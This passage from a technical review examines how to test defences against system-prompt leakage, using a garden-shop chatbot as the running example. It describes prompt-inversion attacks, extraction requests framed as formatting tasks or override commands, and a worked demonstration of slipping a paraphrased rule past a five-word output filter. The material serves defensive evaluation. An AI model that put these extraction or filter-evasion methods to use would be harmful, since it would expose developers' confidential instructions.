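Here *w*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ′ are the words at position *i* before and after the change, and *L* is the length of the text.

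Dictionary replacement tends to change fewer words than its setting specifies. Harel-Canada and Sahai gave each word a 30% chance of replacement but left it unchanged if WordNet had no synonym, so their effective rate was "materially lower than 30%". If four of the discount rule's eleven words have a usable synonym, the expected rate is 0.3 × 4/11, or 11%. Their masked-model version changes 30% of the words with four or more letters. The discount rule has seven such words, so two would change, or 18% of the sentence. If a defence passes the dictionary test at 30% but fails the masked-model test at the same setting, the reason may be that the masked-model test changed more words.

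*Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation* (2023) notes that a later word swap can reverse an earlier one and restore the original sentence. The paper's program discards such copies. A tester who keeps them would count unchanged text as a perturbation that the defence had survived.

Swaps usually change more words than the set rate implies, because each one moves two words. The three swaps in the table moved six of eleven words, or 55%. Wei and Zou observe that many swaps amount to shuffling the whole sentence, and they blame this for their poorer results at settings of 30% and above.

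The formula fails when a rewrite changes the length of the text. The longer back-translation in the table differs from the original at nine of eleven positions, mostly because two early insertions shift the later words. The word edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, is only three. Dividing this by eleven gives 27%, which describes the change more fairly.

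### Checking that the meaning survived

A paraphrase that no longer states the rule cannot test whether a filter recognises it. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a thorough procedure to keep paraphrases faithful to the original. They were testing whether models answer reworded questions consistently and did not study leaks.

GPT-4.1-mini writes the paraphrases. A filter then removes any that are too close to the original. It divides the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and keeps only paraphrases that score below 0.8. The 10% paraphrase in the table scores 10/11, or 0.91, and would be removed, while the 30% one scores 0.73 and would stay.

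The meaning of each pair is then checked in two ways. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether both versions request the same information, and a separate model tests whether each version implies the other, with a threshold of 0.75. The test runs in both directions because a paraphrase can drop a detail. For example, "Answer in three short sentences" implies "Answer in short sentences", but not the reverse. Using a separate model also helps because GPT-4.1-mini may overlook its own mistakes. People checked about 1,250 of the pairs, and agreement ranged from 92% to 98% across datasets.

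Simple rules can catch specific kinds of paraphrasing error. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) accepts a paraphrase of a mathematics problem only if it contains exactly the same numbers as the original. Applied to a discount rule, this check would catch a paraphrase that changed "10%", but it would also reject "a tenth off", which is correct.

*SPARTA* (2025) reports that model judges were too lenient, often accepting long, abstract rewrites that read like riddles. It addressed this by using a stricter instruction, keeping only rewrites that received the judge's top mark of 5, and adding filters for punctuation and similarity.

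Zheng and colleagues filter in almost the opposite direction, keeping the 20% of altered prompts with the highest perplexity relative to the original. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. This filter is reasonable when looking for failures, but it tends to select the least natural texts, so the resulting failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate under ordinary rewording.

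### Why noise and paraphrase need separate scales

A good paraphrase preserves the discount rule, so a defence that lets the paraphrase through has leaked the rule. Random noise in 30% of the words removes part of the rule, for example by replacing words with "violin" and "glacier", so a filter that ignores the noisy sentence has not necessarily failed. Passing at "30% noise" is therefore neither easier nor harder than passing at "30% paraphrase", because the two tests measure different things.

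The evidence suggests that a similarity score cannot put paraphrases and noise on one scale. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news texts with random common words, and the average cosine similarity to the original stayed above roughly 0.80. Replacing words with antonyms lowered it about as much as replacing them with synonyms. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) reports similarities of only 64–72% for model paraphrases of mathematical statements, and treats these as evidence that the meaning survived. The two studies used different texts and embedding models, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Still, a tester who used a threshold of 0.8 could keep the noise and discard the paraphrases.

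Similarity scores also fall as more words are changed, even when every change is meant to preserve the sense. With the method of Vladika and colleagues, average similarity on news texts fell from 91 out of 100 with a quarter of the words replaced to 60 with all of them replaced. The topic largely survived, since a classifier trained on the fully replaced texts identified it 83.0% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the originals. A leak test also has to check whether the details of the text survived.

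The choice of perturbation can reverse a comparison, as Harel-Canada and Sahai's results for watermarks (hidden marks that identify text as AI-generated) show. On the smaller of their two models, their own watermark was still detectable in 100% of texts after synonym replacement, and a rival, SynthID, in 85%. After paraphrasing by DIPPER, their watermark was detectable in 12% of texts and SynthID in 29%. Averaging both tests into a single robustness score would hide this reversal.

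### Separate synonym sources for tester and defender

Suppose the garden shop's filter uses a dictionary to treat "client" as "customer" before it looks for the discount rule. A tester who takes synonyms from the same dictionary will find that the filter works very well, but an attacker who writes "shopper" may still get past it.

The 2021 benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues measured this effect in an earlier generation of systems, when researchers were defending BERT-based text classifiers against word substitution. Several defences had been tested with the synonym lists they were built on. Li, Xu and colleagues instead took the attackers' synonyms from one set of word vectors and the defenders' from another. They also ran three defences with the attackers' list to see how much it helped. On news articles under an attack called TextFooler, accuracy was as follows:

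| Defence | Separate lists | Shared list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |

Between 11 and 16 percentage points of the apparent protection came from knowing the attackers' vocabulary. About 70% of the words in the defenders' separate list were also in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. Lists from completely unrelated sources might have produced a larger gap.

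Likewise, if a developer trained a leak detector on paraphrases from one model, the tester should generate paraphrases with a different model and preferably include some written by people.

### The same change as a test and as a defence

To test their attack, Ye and colleagues replaced words in a model's answers with synonyms, imitating edits that a system or a person might make before an attacker sees the answers. A developer could make the same replacements in every answer as a defence.

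Text changes used as tests need different evidence from those used as defences. A test only has to represent changes that could plausibly happen, and its drawbacks end with the experiment. A defence has to hinder the attacker while keeping the answers useful, and its drawbacks affect customers in every conversation. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), which covers attacks that plant instructions in documents, found that paraphrasing users' queries gave little protection, especially once the attacker expected it.

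Random changes can also be part of a more elaborate defence. SAFER, for example, classifies many randomly reworded copies of a text and combines the results. If a tester then applies random synonym replacement to the input, the experiment includes two rounds of replacement, and the report should give the rate for each.

### What changes, and who changes it

"Robust to paraphrase" can refer to four different texts, and a pass has a different meaning for each.

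| Text that changes | Who would change it in real use | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|
| Visible output | The defender, or anyone who edits the answer before the attacker sees it | Attackers cannot reconstruct the prompt from answers altered in this way |
| Attacker's request | The attacker | The defence does not depend on the wording of familiar requests |
| Leaked text | The model, often because the attacker asks for a rewording | The output filter and the leakage metric recognise the prompt's content in other words |
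| Hidden prompt | The developer, who edits it or writes a new one | The protection is not limited to one particular prompt |

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) chose five rewordings of each attack request before measuring anything. A phrase-matching filter blocked fewer of the rewordings than of the originals. A real attacker could instead search for the rewording that works best.

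For leaked text, a tester can borrow the method of *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a paper on models that screen answers for safety. The method is to collect paraphrases of an answer, remove any that a judge marks as changing the meaning, and compare the screening model's scores, which should match. For the garden shop, the paraphrases would be different ways of giving away the discount rule.

Zheng and colleagues divide a hidden prompt into parts, such as the role, the main instruction and the output format, and then alter one part at a time. They measured how well models perform their tasks, but the same approach could show whether a defence protects the shop's discount rule as well as the prompt's opening line.

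The text chosen for rewording has to suit the defence. Nayan and colleagues' AdvGuard reads only incoming queries, so rewording the leaked text cannot test it. Similarly, rewording a request cannot test a filter that reads only answers. If the number of leaks falls, the model may have refused more often, leaving the filter nothing to catch.

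## Changing the visible output to stop prompt reconstruction

Inversion needs only ordinary questions, so filtering requests does not stop it. The defender has to change the answers. The garden shop could replace some words with synonyms, have a second model reword every answer, or make the assistant choose its words more randomly. How much this helps depends on which features of the answers the attacker's inverse model uses, and inverse models have changed a good deal since 2023.

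### From probabilities to plain text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens for Llama-2. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that these probabilities contain traces of the whole prompt. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the probabilities before and after. Far from the replaced word, the probabilities of likely tokens had barely changed, but those of unlikely tokens still differed.

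To turn these traces back into text, the researchers cut the list of numbers into 42 pieces, converted each piece into a vector, and trained a small text-to-text model, T5, to write the prompt from the vectors. After training on about 2.3 million prompts, the attack reached a BLEU score of 59 out of 100 against Llama-2 and recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly. A version that worked from the text of an answer was much weaker, scoring about 26 against Llama-2's chat model and recovering no prompt exactly.

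Morris and colleagues also tried a defence that later studies kept returning to, which is to change the temperature. Temperature, written *τ*, controls how randomly the model chooses its words. It changes each probability *p*ᵢ to

*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*τ*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*τ*)

A temperature *τ* above 1 gives unlikely tokens a better chance, a value below 1 favours the likely ones, and at 0 the model always picks the likeliest. The attack worked best at a temperature of 1 and lost accuracy at higher and lower values, but changing the temperature also moved the model's output away from its normal behaviour. However, the researchers fed the altered probabilities to an inverse model trained on normal ones. An attacker who knows *τ* and has the full list of probabilities can raise each one to the power *τ*, rescale, and recover the original probabilities, except for what was lost to rounding. Hiding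 the unlikely tokens does remove information, and the attack needed almost the entire list to work well.

They advised showing users only text and setting the temperature to 0, which they called the only foolproof protection. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) soon got around this in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* with output2prompt, which makes up for the missing probabilities by pooling many answers. They trained T5 on 30,000 prompts with 64 answers to each, and it reached a BLEU score of 56.8 against the same chat model. To recover system prompts, they asked each application to describe itself, suggest questions and uses, and compare itself with ChatGPT. A temperature of 0 does not prevent this, because different questions still produce different answers.

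More randomness helped the attacker. The BLEU score rose from 45.0 at a temperature of 1 to 56.9 at 1.5. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the differences between answers contain useful information. This is plausible, because 64 nearly identical answers would reveal little more than one. If the inverse model was trained only on answers generated at 1.5, that may also explain part of the gap. Adding more answers eventually helps little, since going from 64 to 256 raised the score by less than a point.

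### Reusing the target model to run backwards

Output2prompt has to learn the whole relation between answers and prompts from examples. Ye and colleagues argue that the target model has already learned most of it. Their attack, Inv2A, which they published at the AAAI conference in 2026, therefore trains only half of an inverse model and uses the target model as the other half:

1. An encoder, taken from T5, reads the answer and converts it into vectors of the kind that the target model uses internally.
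2. The target model, with its weights unchanged, receives these vectors in place of an ordinary input and writes out the prompt.

The encoder's training also has two stages. In the first, it learns to give similar vectors to answers that came from the same prompt. For an answer *y* and another answer *y*⁺ to the same prompt, the training minimises

−log [ e^(*s*(*y*, *y*⁺)/*c*) / Σ e^(*s*(*y*, *y*′)/*c*) ]

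Here *s* measures the similarity of two answers' vectors, *c* is a constant, and the sum runs over answers *y*′ from many prompts. The value is low when *y* is closer to *y*⁺ than to the other answers. In the second stage, the encoder learns from answers paired with their true prompts, so that the target model writes the right prompt.

When reconstructing user prompts from one answer, Inv2A averaged a BLEU score of 41.78 across eight datasets, and output2prompt averaged 35.34. When reconstructing system prompts from eight answers, Inv2A scored 24.34 and output2prompt 21.25. A judge model classified 94.2% of the system prompts recovered by Inv2A as likely to produce outputs similar to those from the original prompts, compared with 79.2% for output2prompt.

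Two further measurements indicate where a defender might interfere. Inv2A passes the answer's words to the target model alongside the encoder's vectors, and when Ye and colleagues left those words out, the BLEU score fell from 35.20 to 16.46. They also found that the encoder shifts the target model's attention towards words that occur in both the prompt and the answer, which in the garden shop's answers might be "spring" and "cats". A defence that replaced these words deliberately would probably hurt the attack more than random synonym replacement, which changes them only by chance, but customers need them too.

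Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, remove Inv2A's need for a copy of the target model's weights. They have the target model generate text from each token in its vocabulary, reverse the order of the tokens, and train a new model on the reversed sequences to predict the previous token instead of the next one. After brief tuning on pairs of prompts and answers, the new model takes a single answer in reverse order and continues into the prompt. They report better results than both older methods on measures of token overlap. However, their stated aim is to find any prompt that would produce a similar answer, which need not be the hidden one, so a tester should compare the result with the hidden prompt itself.

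### Synonyms, swaps and noise in the answers

In their experiment with GPT-2, Ye and colleagues gave the model 2,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and recorded its outputs. Then they perturbed the outputs by synonym replacement, random swap and random word noise, and measured how well GPT-2 could infer the prompts. One measure was the model's average uncertainty about each token of the prompt *x*, given the output *y*:

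*H*(*x* | *y*) = average over *t* of E[−log₂ *P*(*x*ₜ | *y*, *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)]

The other two measures were the probability GPT-2 assigned to the true prompt and the BLEU score of the prompt it wrote when given the output. All three kinds of perturbation made GPT-2 worse at inferring prompts.

This is weak evidence that scrambling answers protects prompts, because GPT-2 had no training in inversion and its BLEU score was only 4.75 even with untouched outputs, so there was almost no reconstruction to prevent.

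Of these three perturbations, the researchers tested the trained attack only against synonym replacement. They also varied the temperature and two settings that exclude unlikely tokens, and they report that the attack coped well with different values of those two. With synonyms, Inv2A kept its lead over output2prompt. This shows that Inv2A is still the better attack on altered answers, but a lead can stay the same while both attacks get much worse. The temperature results, in BLEU, are more informative:

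| Temperature | Inv2A | Output2prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.42 | 29.59 |
| 1.0 | 34.84 | 29.08 |
| 2.0 | 30.10 | 24.47 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered Inv2A's score by 15% and output2prompt's by 17%. This is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found, probably because the attacker in this test had only one answer per prompt and could not benefit from variety. A low temperature does not help the defender here either, since the attack did best at 0.5.

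Even the fall at 2.0 is hard to interpret. The attack had trained on answers generated at a temperature of 1.5, so some of the fall may come from unfamiliar text that a retrained attacker would handle better. The sampling settings also limited the model to its 50 most likely tokens at each step, which keeps answers more orderly than they would otherwise be at 2.0. Ye and colleagues say that the attack's losses become severe beyond 2.0, but they say the outputs in that case differ drastically from their original form, which customers would notice too.

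Random swap and random word noise have results only for a model that could barely invert anything. Those results may not carry over to Inv2A, which would have to be tested directly. Its encoder is meant to remove noise, and swaps keep every word of the answer, so they might have little effect. But Inv2A also relies heavily on the answer's own text, so scrambling that text could weaken the attack badly.

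Neither experiment tested paraphrasing as a defence, and for the garden shop this gap matters more. The shop might well have a second model reword each answer, but no shop would send customers sentences with swapped words or random nouns.

The robustness tests also covered only user prompts, where the attacker has a single answer. An attacker who wants a system prompt can collect many answers, and random changes then tend to cancel out. Suppose the shop's filter replaces each word with a probability of 30%, independently in every answer, and that eight answers all contain the word "spring" before filtering. The chance that the filter removes it from all eight is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000. A fixed rule that always replaced "spring" would avoid this, but an attacker could learn the rule.

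### Noise inside the model

The defender can also disturb the computation that produces the answers. Ye and colleagues added random numbers to the first hidden layer of the target model. They chose an early layer because early layers seemed to carry most of the information that Inv2A uses. The added noise reduced reconstruction more than raising the temperature did.

It also made the model worse at its normal job. At the setting the researchers considered a relative balance, with noise of standard deviation 0.025 in one part of the layer, the BLEU score of the model's ordinary outputs fell by about 8%. BLEU compares wording, so it can't distinguish harmless rephrasing from a missing fact, such as when the garden assistant leaves out its warning to cat owners about lilies.

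An attacker with a copy of the model might adapt to this defence too, by adding the same kind of noise and training on the results. Small differences between the copy and the target do little to stop the attack on their own. When Ye and colleagues applied an encoder trained on the full model to a version with weights rounded to 4 bits, the attack still scored 36.09. Rounding is not the same as adding fresh noise to every answer, so this does not prove that the noise defence would fail, but it is a reason to test a retrained attacker. The researchers describe this kind of noise as promising but not yet robust.

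### Rewritten answers can help the attacker

Paraphrase seems a natural defence because it moves the answer away from the kind of wording the inverse model was trained on. However, Inv2A has an optional step that uses paraphrase to help the attacker. Sometimes the wording of the answer the attacker gets causes a poor reconstruction, and a reworded version may give a better one.

The step begins when the recovered prompt does not explain the answer well enough. The attacker asks the target model for three rewrites of the answer, recovers a prompt from each, and checks which prompt would have been most likely to produce the answer that the attacker actually saw. In symbols, the attacker picks the rewrite *ỹ* that maximises

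*P*(*y* | *f*⁻¹(*ỹ*))

One round raised the BLEU score from 35.20 to 35.97, and a second round raised it to 36.06. The share of prompts that the judge accepted as equivalent rose from 65.6% to 69.1% and then 69.5%. The gains are small overall, but only about 15% of the samples triggered the search. If all of the improvement came from those samples, the first round raised their scores by about five BLEU points on average.

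The result shows that rewording an answer can make the prompt easier to recover, so a tester cannot assume that a paraphrase makes recovery harder. It does not show that a paraphrasing defence would help the attacker, because the attacker needs the original answer to check the candidates, and the defence would have replaced it.

### When a fall in reconstruction means protection

Suppose the garden shop adds a rewording step and the attacker's score drops by half. Before concluding that the defence works, the shop would need to know whether its answers also became less useful, and whether the attacker had a chance to train on reworded answers.

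The published results only partly show whether the answers stay useful. For noise inside the model, Ye and colleagues plot both how much the defence hurts the attacker and how much it hurts the user. For temperature and synonyms, they report only the effect on the attacker. A 15% drop in the attacker's results at a temperature of 2.0 may or may not be worthwhile, depending on how much worse the answers became. If they worsened by as much, a shop using this defence might have done as well by telling its customers less.

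Training matters because a lower score can come from less information or from a confused attacker. Let *x* be the hidden prompt, *y* the original answer and *z* the altered answer. If the filter that turns *y* into *z* never reads the prompt, then

*I*(*x*; *z*) ≤ *I*(*x*; *y*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one text reduces uncertainty about the other. Filtering therefore cannot add information about the prompt, but it may remove very little. A filter that replaced every word with a fixed code word, a different one for each, would remove none at all. An inverse model trained on normal English would fail completely, and one trained on the coded answers could learn to read them.

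A tester can separate the two causes by training two attackers, one on normal answers and one on altered answers. In an invented example, the first attacker scores 35 on normal answers and 20 on altered ones, while the second scores 32 on altered ones. A report that included only the first attacker would show a drop of 15 points, but the shop can rely on a drop of 3 at most. Both attackers should have the same number of training examples, or the comparison will also measure the effect of extra data.

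Retraining takes too little compute to justify leaving it out. Zhang and colleagues needed four hours on one graphics card for each inverse model, and Ye and colleagues needed three hours on eight cards.

### What a trained attacker can do with paraphrases

The most direct evidence that attackers can learn to undo rewording comes from research on detecting AI-written text. People paraphrase such text to get it past detectors, so Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, tried to recover the original wording. They had language models paraphrase Reddit comments and machine-written replies to those comments, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to turn each paraphrase back into its original.

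For machine-written text, the paraphrases scored 17 out of 100 in BLEU against the originals. One attempt by the trained model to restore the originals scored 34, and the best of 100 attempts scored 51. That last score overstates what an attacker could do, because picking the best attempt requires the original. Human-written text was harder to restore. Its paraphrases scored 8, one attempt scored 13, and the best of 100 scored 25. A chatbot's answers are machine-written, so a shop that paraphrases them is relying on paraphrasing for the kind of text that is easier to restore.

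The attacker does not need to know which paraphraser the shop uses. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested their model on human-written comments paraphrased by GPT-4, though they had not trained it on any GPT-4 paraphrases. One attempt raised the score from 21 to 26, the same five-point gain as with the paraphrasers it was trained on.

Asking a model to reverse a paraphrase without training it for the task was much less effective. In one attempt on the machine-written text, GPT-4 scored 20, hardly more than the 17 that the paraphrases scored unaltered. A tester who tried only this method would greatly underestimate how much of the wording an attacker can restore.

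But training on altered text does not guarantee a strong attacker. Rivera Soto and colleagues also trained output2prompt on their paraphrases, and it scored 0 on single attempts. They attribute this to its smaller size and its need for several outputs per prompt. If a tester had used output2prompt as the only retrained attacker, paraphrasing would have appeared to give perfect protection.

All these scores measure how well the answer's original wording is recovered, but the shop wants to protect the prompt behind the answer. An attacker could undo the paraphrase and then reconstruct the prompt from the restored answer, though some errors from the first step would carry over. Training one inverse model directly on pairs of reworded answers and true prompts is probably simpler.

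Several recent evaluations use this direct design for user prompts, although they alter the prompt before it reaches the model, not the answer afterwards. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026), one defence paraphrases the user's question on the user's own device. Another replaces each token with a random alternative, usually one of similar meaning. For each defence, the researchers fine-tune a version of GPT-2 to recover the original questions from the altered ones, and score the results with ROUGE-L. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) tests a rewriting tool called DAMPER in a similar way. The attacker runs public texts with private details already marked through DAMPER, then trains on the pairs of original and rewritten texts.

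An attacker may also be able to learn from intercepted data without knowing the original text. *DeepInvert* (2026) considers users who send a cloud service disguised vectors instead of readable text. An earlier attack, InvBert, could learn only from vectors whose original text was known, while DeepInvert also learns from vectors even when the attacker doesn't know the text.

An attacker who wants to recover users' prompts can easily collect pairs by sending their own prompts to the defended service and saving the answers. Collecting pairs for the garden shop's system prompt is harder, because the application has only one and the attacker cannot vary it. The attacker would have to run a similar model with thousands of invented system prompts, add a rewording step like the shop's, and train on the outputs. The GPT-4 result suggests the imitation need not be exact. A tester who works for the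 shop can use the real rewording step, which gives a more cautious estimate of the risk.

### Hidden states and images

In distributed inference, the computers send each other hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. These reveal more than text does. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used the last layer of GPT-2 to recover up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. *Hidden No More* (ICML 2025) reports nearly perfect recovery from several newer models. That attack still worked when the defender shuffled the numbers or added noise to them, which earlier work had considered safe.

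*LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) reports a defence, called mid-lite, that looks far more successful. An attack on GPT-2's hidden states recovered about 81% of tokens without the defence and less than 1% with it. But the study also calculated that guessing the most common token would recover almost 5%, so the attack did worse than a guess that doesn't use the hidden states at all. The result shows that mid-lite defeated this particular attack, but not how much a better one could recover.

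In the same study, the attack with no defence in place recovered every token of some clinical notes written from templates, but only 63% of the tokens in a sample from Wikipedia. Predictable text is easier to recover, so a defence tested on one kind of prompt may do better or worse on another.

Research on image generators has tested output changes more directly. Sellers on online marketplaces charge for prompts and display sample images to attract buyers, and attackers try to work out the prompt from the sample. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured how well their attack, Prometheus, coped with altered images:

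| Change to the image | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Puzzle pattern | 61.1% |
| Random noise | 58.3% |
| Repeated text watermark | 41.7% |
| PromptGuard | 27.8% |
| PromptGuard, attacker uses another caption model | 67.9% |

Random noise had little effect. In *PROMPTMINER*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with a different attack. Noise lowered the similarity between recovered and true prompts only from 0.591 to 0.572. The watermark worked better in the test of Prometheus, but it covers the picture the seller wants to show.

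PromptGuard makes changes too small to see, designed to mislead the model that Prometheus uses to describe images. Zhao and colleagues calculated the changes for one version of that model, and the protection seemed to disappear when the attacker switched to a larger version, without retraining. The 67.9% does not mean that PromptGuard helps attackers, because the larger model may describe images better. The researchers would have had to run the larger model on unprotected images as well to find out whether any protection was left.

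## Rewording the attacker's request and the leaked text

Suppose the garden shop has told its assistant never to reveal its instructions and has also installed a filter that checks the answers. Rewording the attacker's request tests whether the assistant still follows that instruction, and rewording the leaked text tests whether the filter still catches it, so a defence can pass either test and fail the other.

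### Three defences against three kinds of request

In a 2025 test framework called SPE-LLM, Das and colleagues compared a defensive instruction, a sandwich defence that puts such instructions before and after the prompt, and a filter that replaces an answer with a refusal if it contains the whole prompt or a long enough piece of it.

The researchers attacked each defence with three kinds of request: step-by-step directions, examples of the desired reply, and a request placed between harmless questions. The table shows the percentage of prompts extracted, with a range where the three gave different results. There are 1,250 short task prompts, 200 long application prompts and 254 short role descriptions.

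| Model | Prompts | No defence | Instruction | Sandwich | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Short tasks | 92–99 | 7.0 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Llama-3 | Long | 68–93 | 16.5 | 0–5 | 1–4 |
| Llama-3 | Roles | 67–98 | 0 | 0 | 0–32 |
| Falcon-3 | Short tasks | 87–95 | 1.4 | 0–1 | 1–2 |
| Falcon-3 | Long | 54–76 | 10.0 | 1–6 | 1–2 |
| Falcon-3 | Roles | 82–85 | 78.7 | 0–1 | 1–7 |
| Gemma-2 | Short tasks | 76–88 | 68.0 | 19–39 | 2–5 |
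| Gemma-2 | Long | 79–89 | 74.5 | 40–68 | 0–2 |
| Gemma-2 | Roles | 68–83 | 64.6 | 48–61 | 2–21 |
| GPT-4 | Short tasks | 86–99 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| GPT-4 | Long | 46–87 | 0 | 0–1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Roles | 97–99 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Short tasks | 45–68 | 0 | 0 | 0–2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Long | 63–80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Roles | 29–41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two GPT models leaked almost nothing with any of the defences. The instruction had an unpredictable effect on the smaller models. With it, Falcon-3 leaked 1.4% of the short task prompts but 78.7% of the role descriptions. Gemma-2 did worst overall, but the model Das and colleagues cite is TxGemma, a version built for research on medical treatments, so the result may not apply to the ordinary Gemma-2.

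The filter did well, but all three kinds of request ask for the exact text, and exact copies are the easiest leaks for a filter to catch. Even so, 32% of role descriptions got past it on Llama-3 when the request was placed between harmless questions. Those outputs were probably slightly altered copies, since they were close enough to the prompt to count as extractions but contained no piece of it long enough to trigger the filter.

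### Identical figures for different attacks

The instruction column has no ranges because Das and colleagues report exactly the same percentage for all three kinds of request in all fifteen rows. In seven rows the figure is 0%, which could easily happen, but the other eight ties are hard to explain. On Llama-3, the rate for short task prompts is 6.96%, so each kind of request would have had to extract exactly 87 of the 1,250 prompts. If the three results were independent and the true rate was 7% each time, a three-way tie would happen about once in 900 experiments. The results are not fully independent, since some prompts may leak whatever the request. But the sandwich defence shows no such ties on Gemma-2, where the three kinds of request extracted 24%, 19% and 39% of the short task prompts.

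The most likely explanation for the identical figures is that somebody copied the results for one kind of request into all three columns. Averaging over the three kinds would also produce identical figures, but all eight correspond to whole numbers of prompts, and an average of three counts is a whole number only about a third of the time. The researchers apparently did run all three kinds, because the paper plots other scores for each kind separately.

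If so, the table shows how the instruction performed against one kind of request, and we don't know which. The table is not evidence that an instruction works equally well however the attacker asks.

Results from Jawad and Brunel suggest that how well a defence works can depend on the kind of request. They added a sentence forbidding disclosure to the system prompts of GPT-4.1-mini and counted leaks with their judge. Leaks fell from 78% to 47% with polite requests, and from 34% to 18% with commands to override earlier instructions. With Raccoon, a collection of 59 varied requests, they fell only from 59% to 51%. The sentence prevented almost half of the leaks from override commands but only about a seventh of those from Raccoon. With GPT-4o-mini, it prevented roughly half of the leaks from each group.

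These comparisons involve different strategies, so they do not isolate the effect of wording. A paraphrase test would keep the strategy and change only the words. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) used GPT-4 to paraphrase five handwritten requests into 100 more, which would suit such a test. But they pooled the answers to find the best guess at each prompt, so their success rates do not show how much the results varied between wordings.

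### Extraction framed as formatting

An attacker can also make the request look like a different task. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 system prompts with invented secrets and kept 46 that the models had refused to disclose when asked directly. They then asked seven models to output the prompt in another format or code, after checking that the model could produce that format or code. A judge counted full, partial, paraphrased and encoded disclosures as leaks.

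Formats used for software configuration files were the most effective. With one of them, GPT-4.1-mini leaked 96% of the prompts, LLaMA-3-8B 89% and Gemini-2.5-flash 61%. With Morse code, no model leaked more than 20%. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the models treat such a request as a harmless text conversion, and that training them to refuse open requests for secrets does not generalise to it.

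The paper's averages for categories of format are less reliable. For GPT-4.1-mini, it reports an average success rate of 98% for structured formats, although one format in that category succeeded only 24% of the time. The 98% may be the share of prompts that leaked in at least one format, which would be useful to a defender but is not an average.

It is also unclear how much of the leakage comes from the formatting. Sahu and colleagues noticed that plain requests with the same meaning often had different outcomes, and that adding one word to a formatting request consistently raised its success rate. They give no leak rates for the plain rewordings. They selected prompts that had not leaked under a direct request, and some of these would probably have leaked on a second attempt of any kind. A tester could check this by sending as many plain paraphrases as formatting requests.

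Rewording the defence can also reduce leaks. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite the confidentiality instructions as explicit rules that take priority over anything the user asks. With the same configuration format, leaks fell from 96% to 63% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 61% to 4% on Gemini-2.5-flash.

### Detectors that read requests

A separate detector can screen requests before the model sees them. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one that protects agent skills, which are hidden files of instructions that an AI agent follows for a particular kind of task. The detector correctly classified all 120 extraction requests and all 120 harmless ones.

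However, the researchers created all 120 extraction requests by rewording ten originals to fit a few fixed scenarios, such as education and role-play. The detector's instructions included a warning about requests disguised as research, auditing or education. The perfect score therefore shows that the detector recognised disguises similar to those described in its instructions.

Leaving out whole families of attack during training is a harder test. When Nayan and colleagues did this, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of requests from the missing family, with no false alarms. *The Model's Tell* (2026) reports a similar test of LeakGauge, a detector for attacks on hidden context. On the model GLM-5.2, the probability that LeakGauge ranked a random attack above a random harmless request was 0.990 for familiar attacks and 0.978 for attacks left out of training.

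AdvGuard also tracks rewording across a session. A classifier first checks each request on its own, and requests that pass are added to a graph that links similar queries. An attacker who keeps rewording the same question therefore leaves a chain of linked requests, even if each looks harmless. But Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that successive attacks need not be similar in meaning, and that a direct attack may succeed on the first attempt.

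Some defences rewrite suspicious requests instead of blocking them. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) compares its own method with one in which GPT-3.5 does this rewriting. In one case, GPT-3.5 removed a command to ignore the instructions but kept the request to check their spelling. On Llama-3.1, the attacker's version of the prompt had an average similarity to the true prompt of 89.3 out of 100 with rewriting and 91.0 without it. The score was 73.2 when there was no hidden prompt, so rewriting removed only about a tenth of the similarity above that level.

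### The five-word filter

Output filters have to catch leaks that reword the hidden prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested a simple filter that returns an empty answer whenever the output shares five consecutive words with the hidden prompt.

Two synonyms are enough to break every such run in the garden shop's discount rule:

> Offer a ten percent reduction only if the customer inquires twice.

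The longest unchanged stretches, "Offer a ten percent" and "only if the customer", are four words each. The filter lets the sentence through, and the attacker learns the whole rule.

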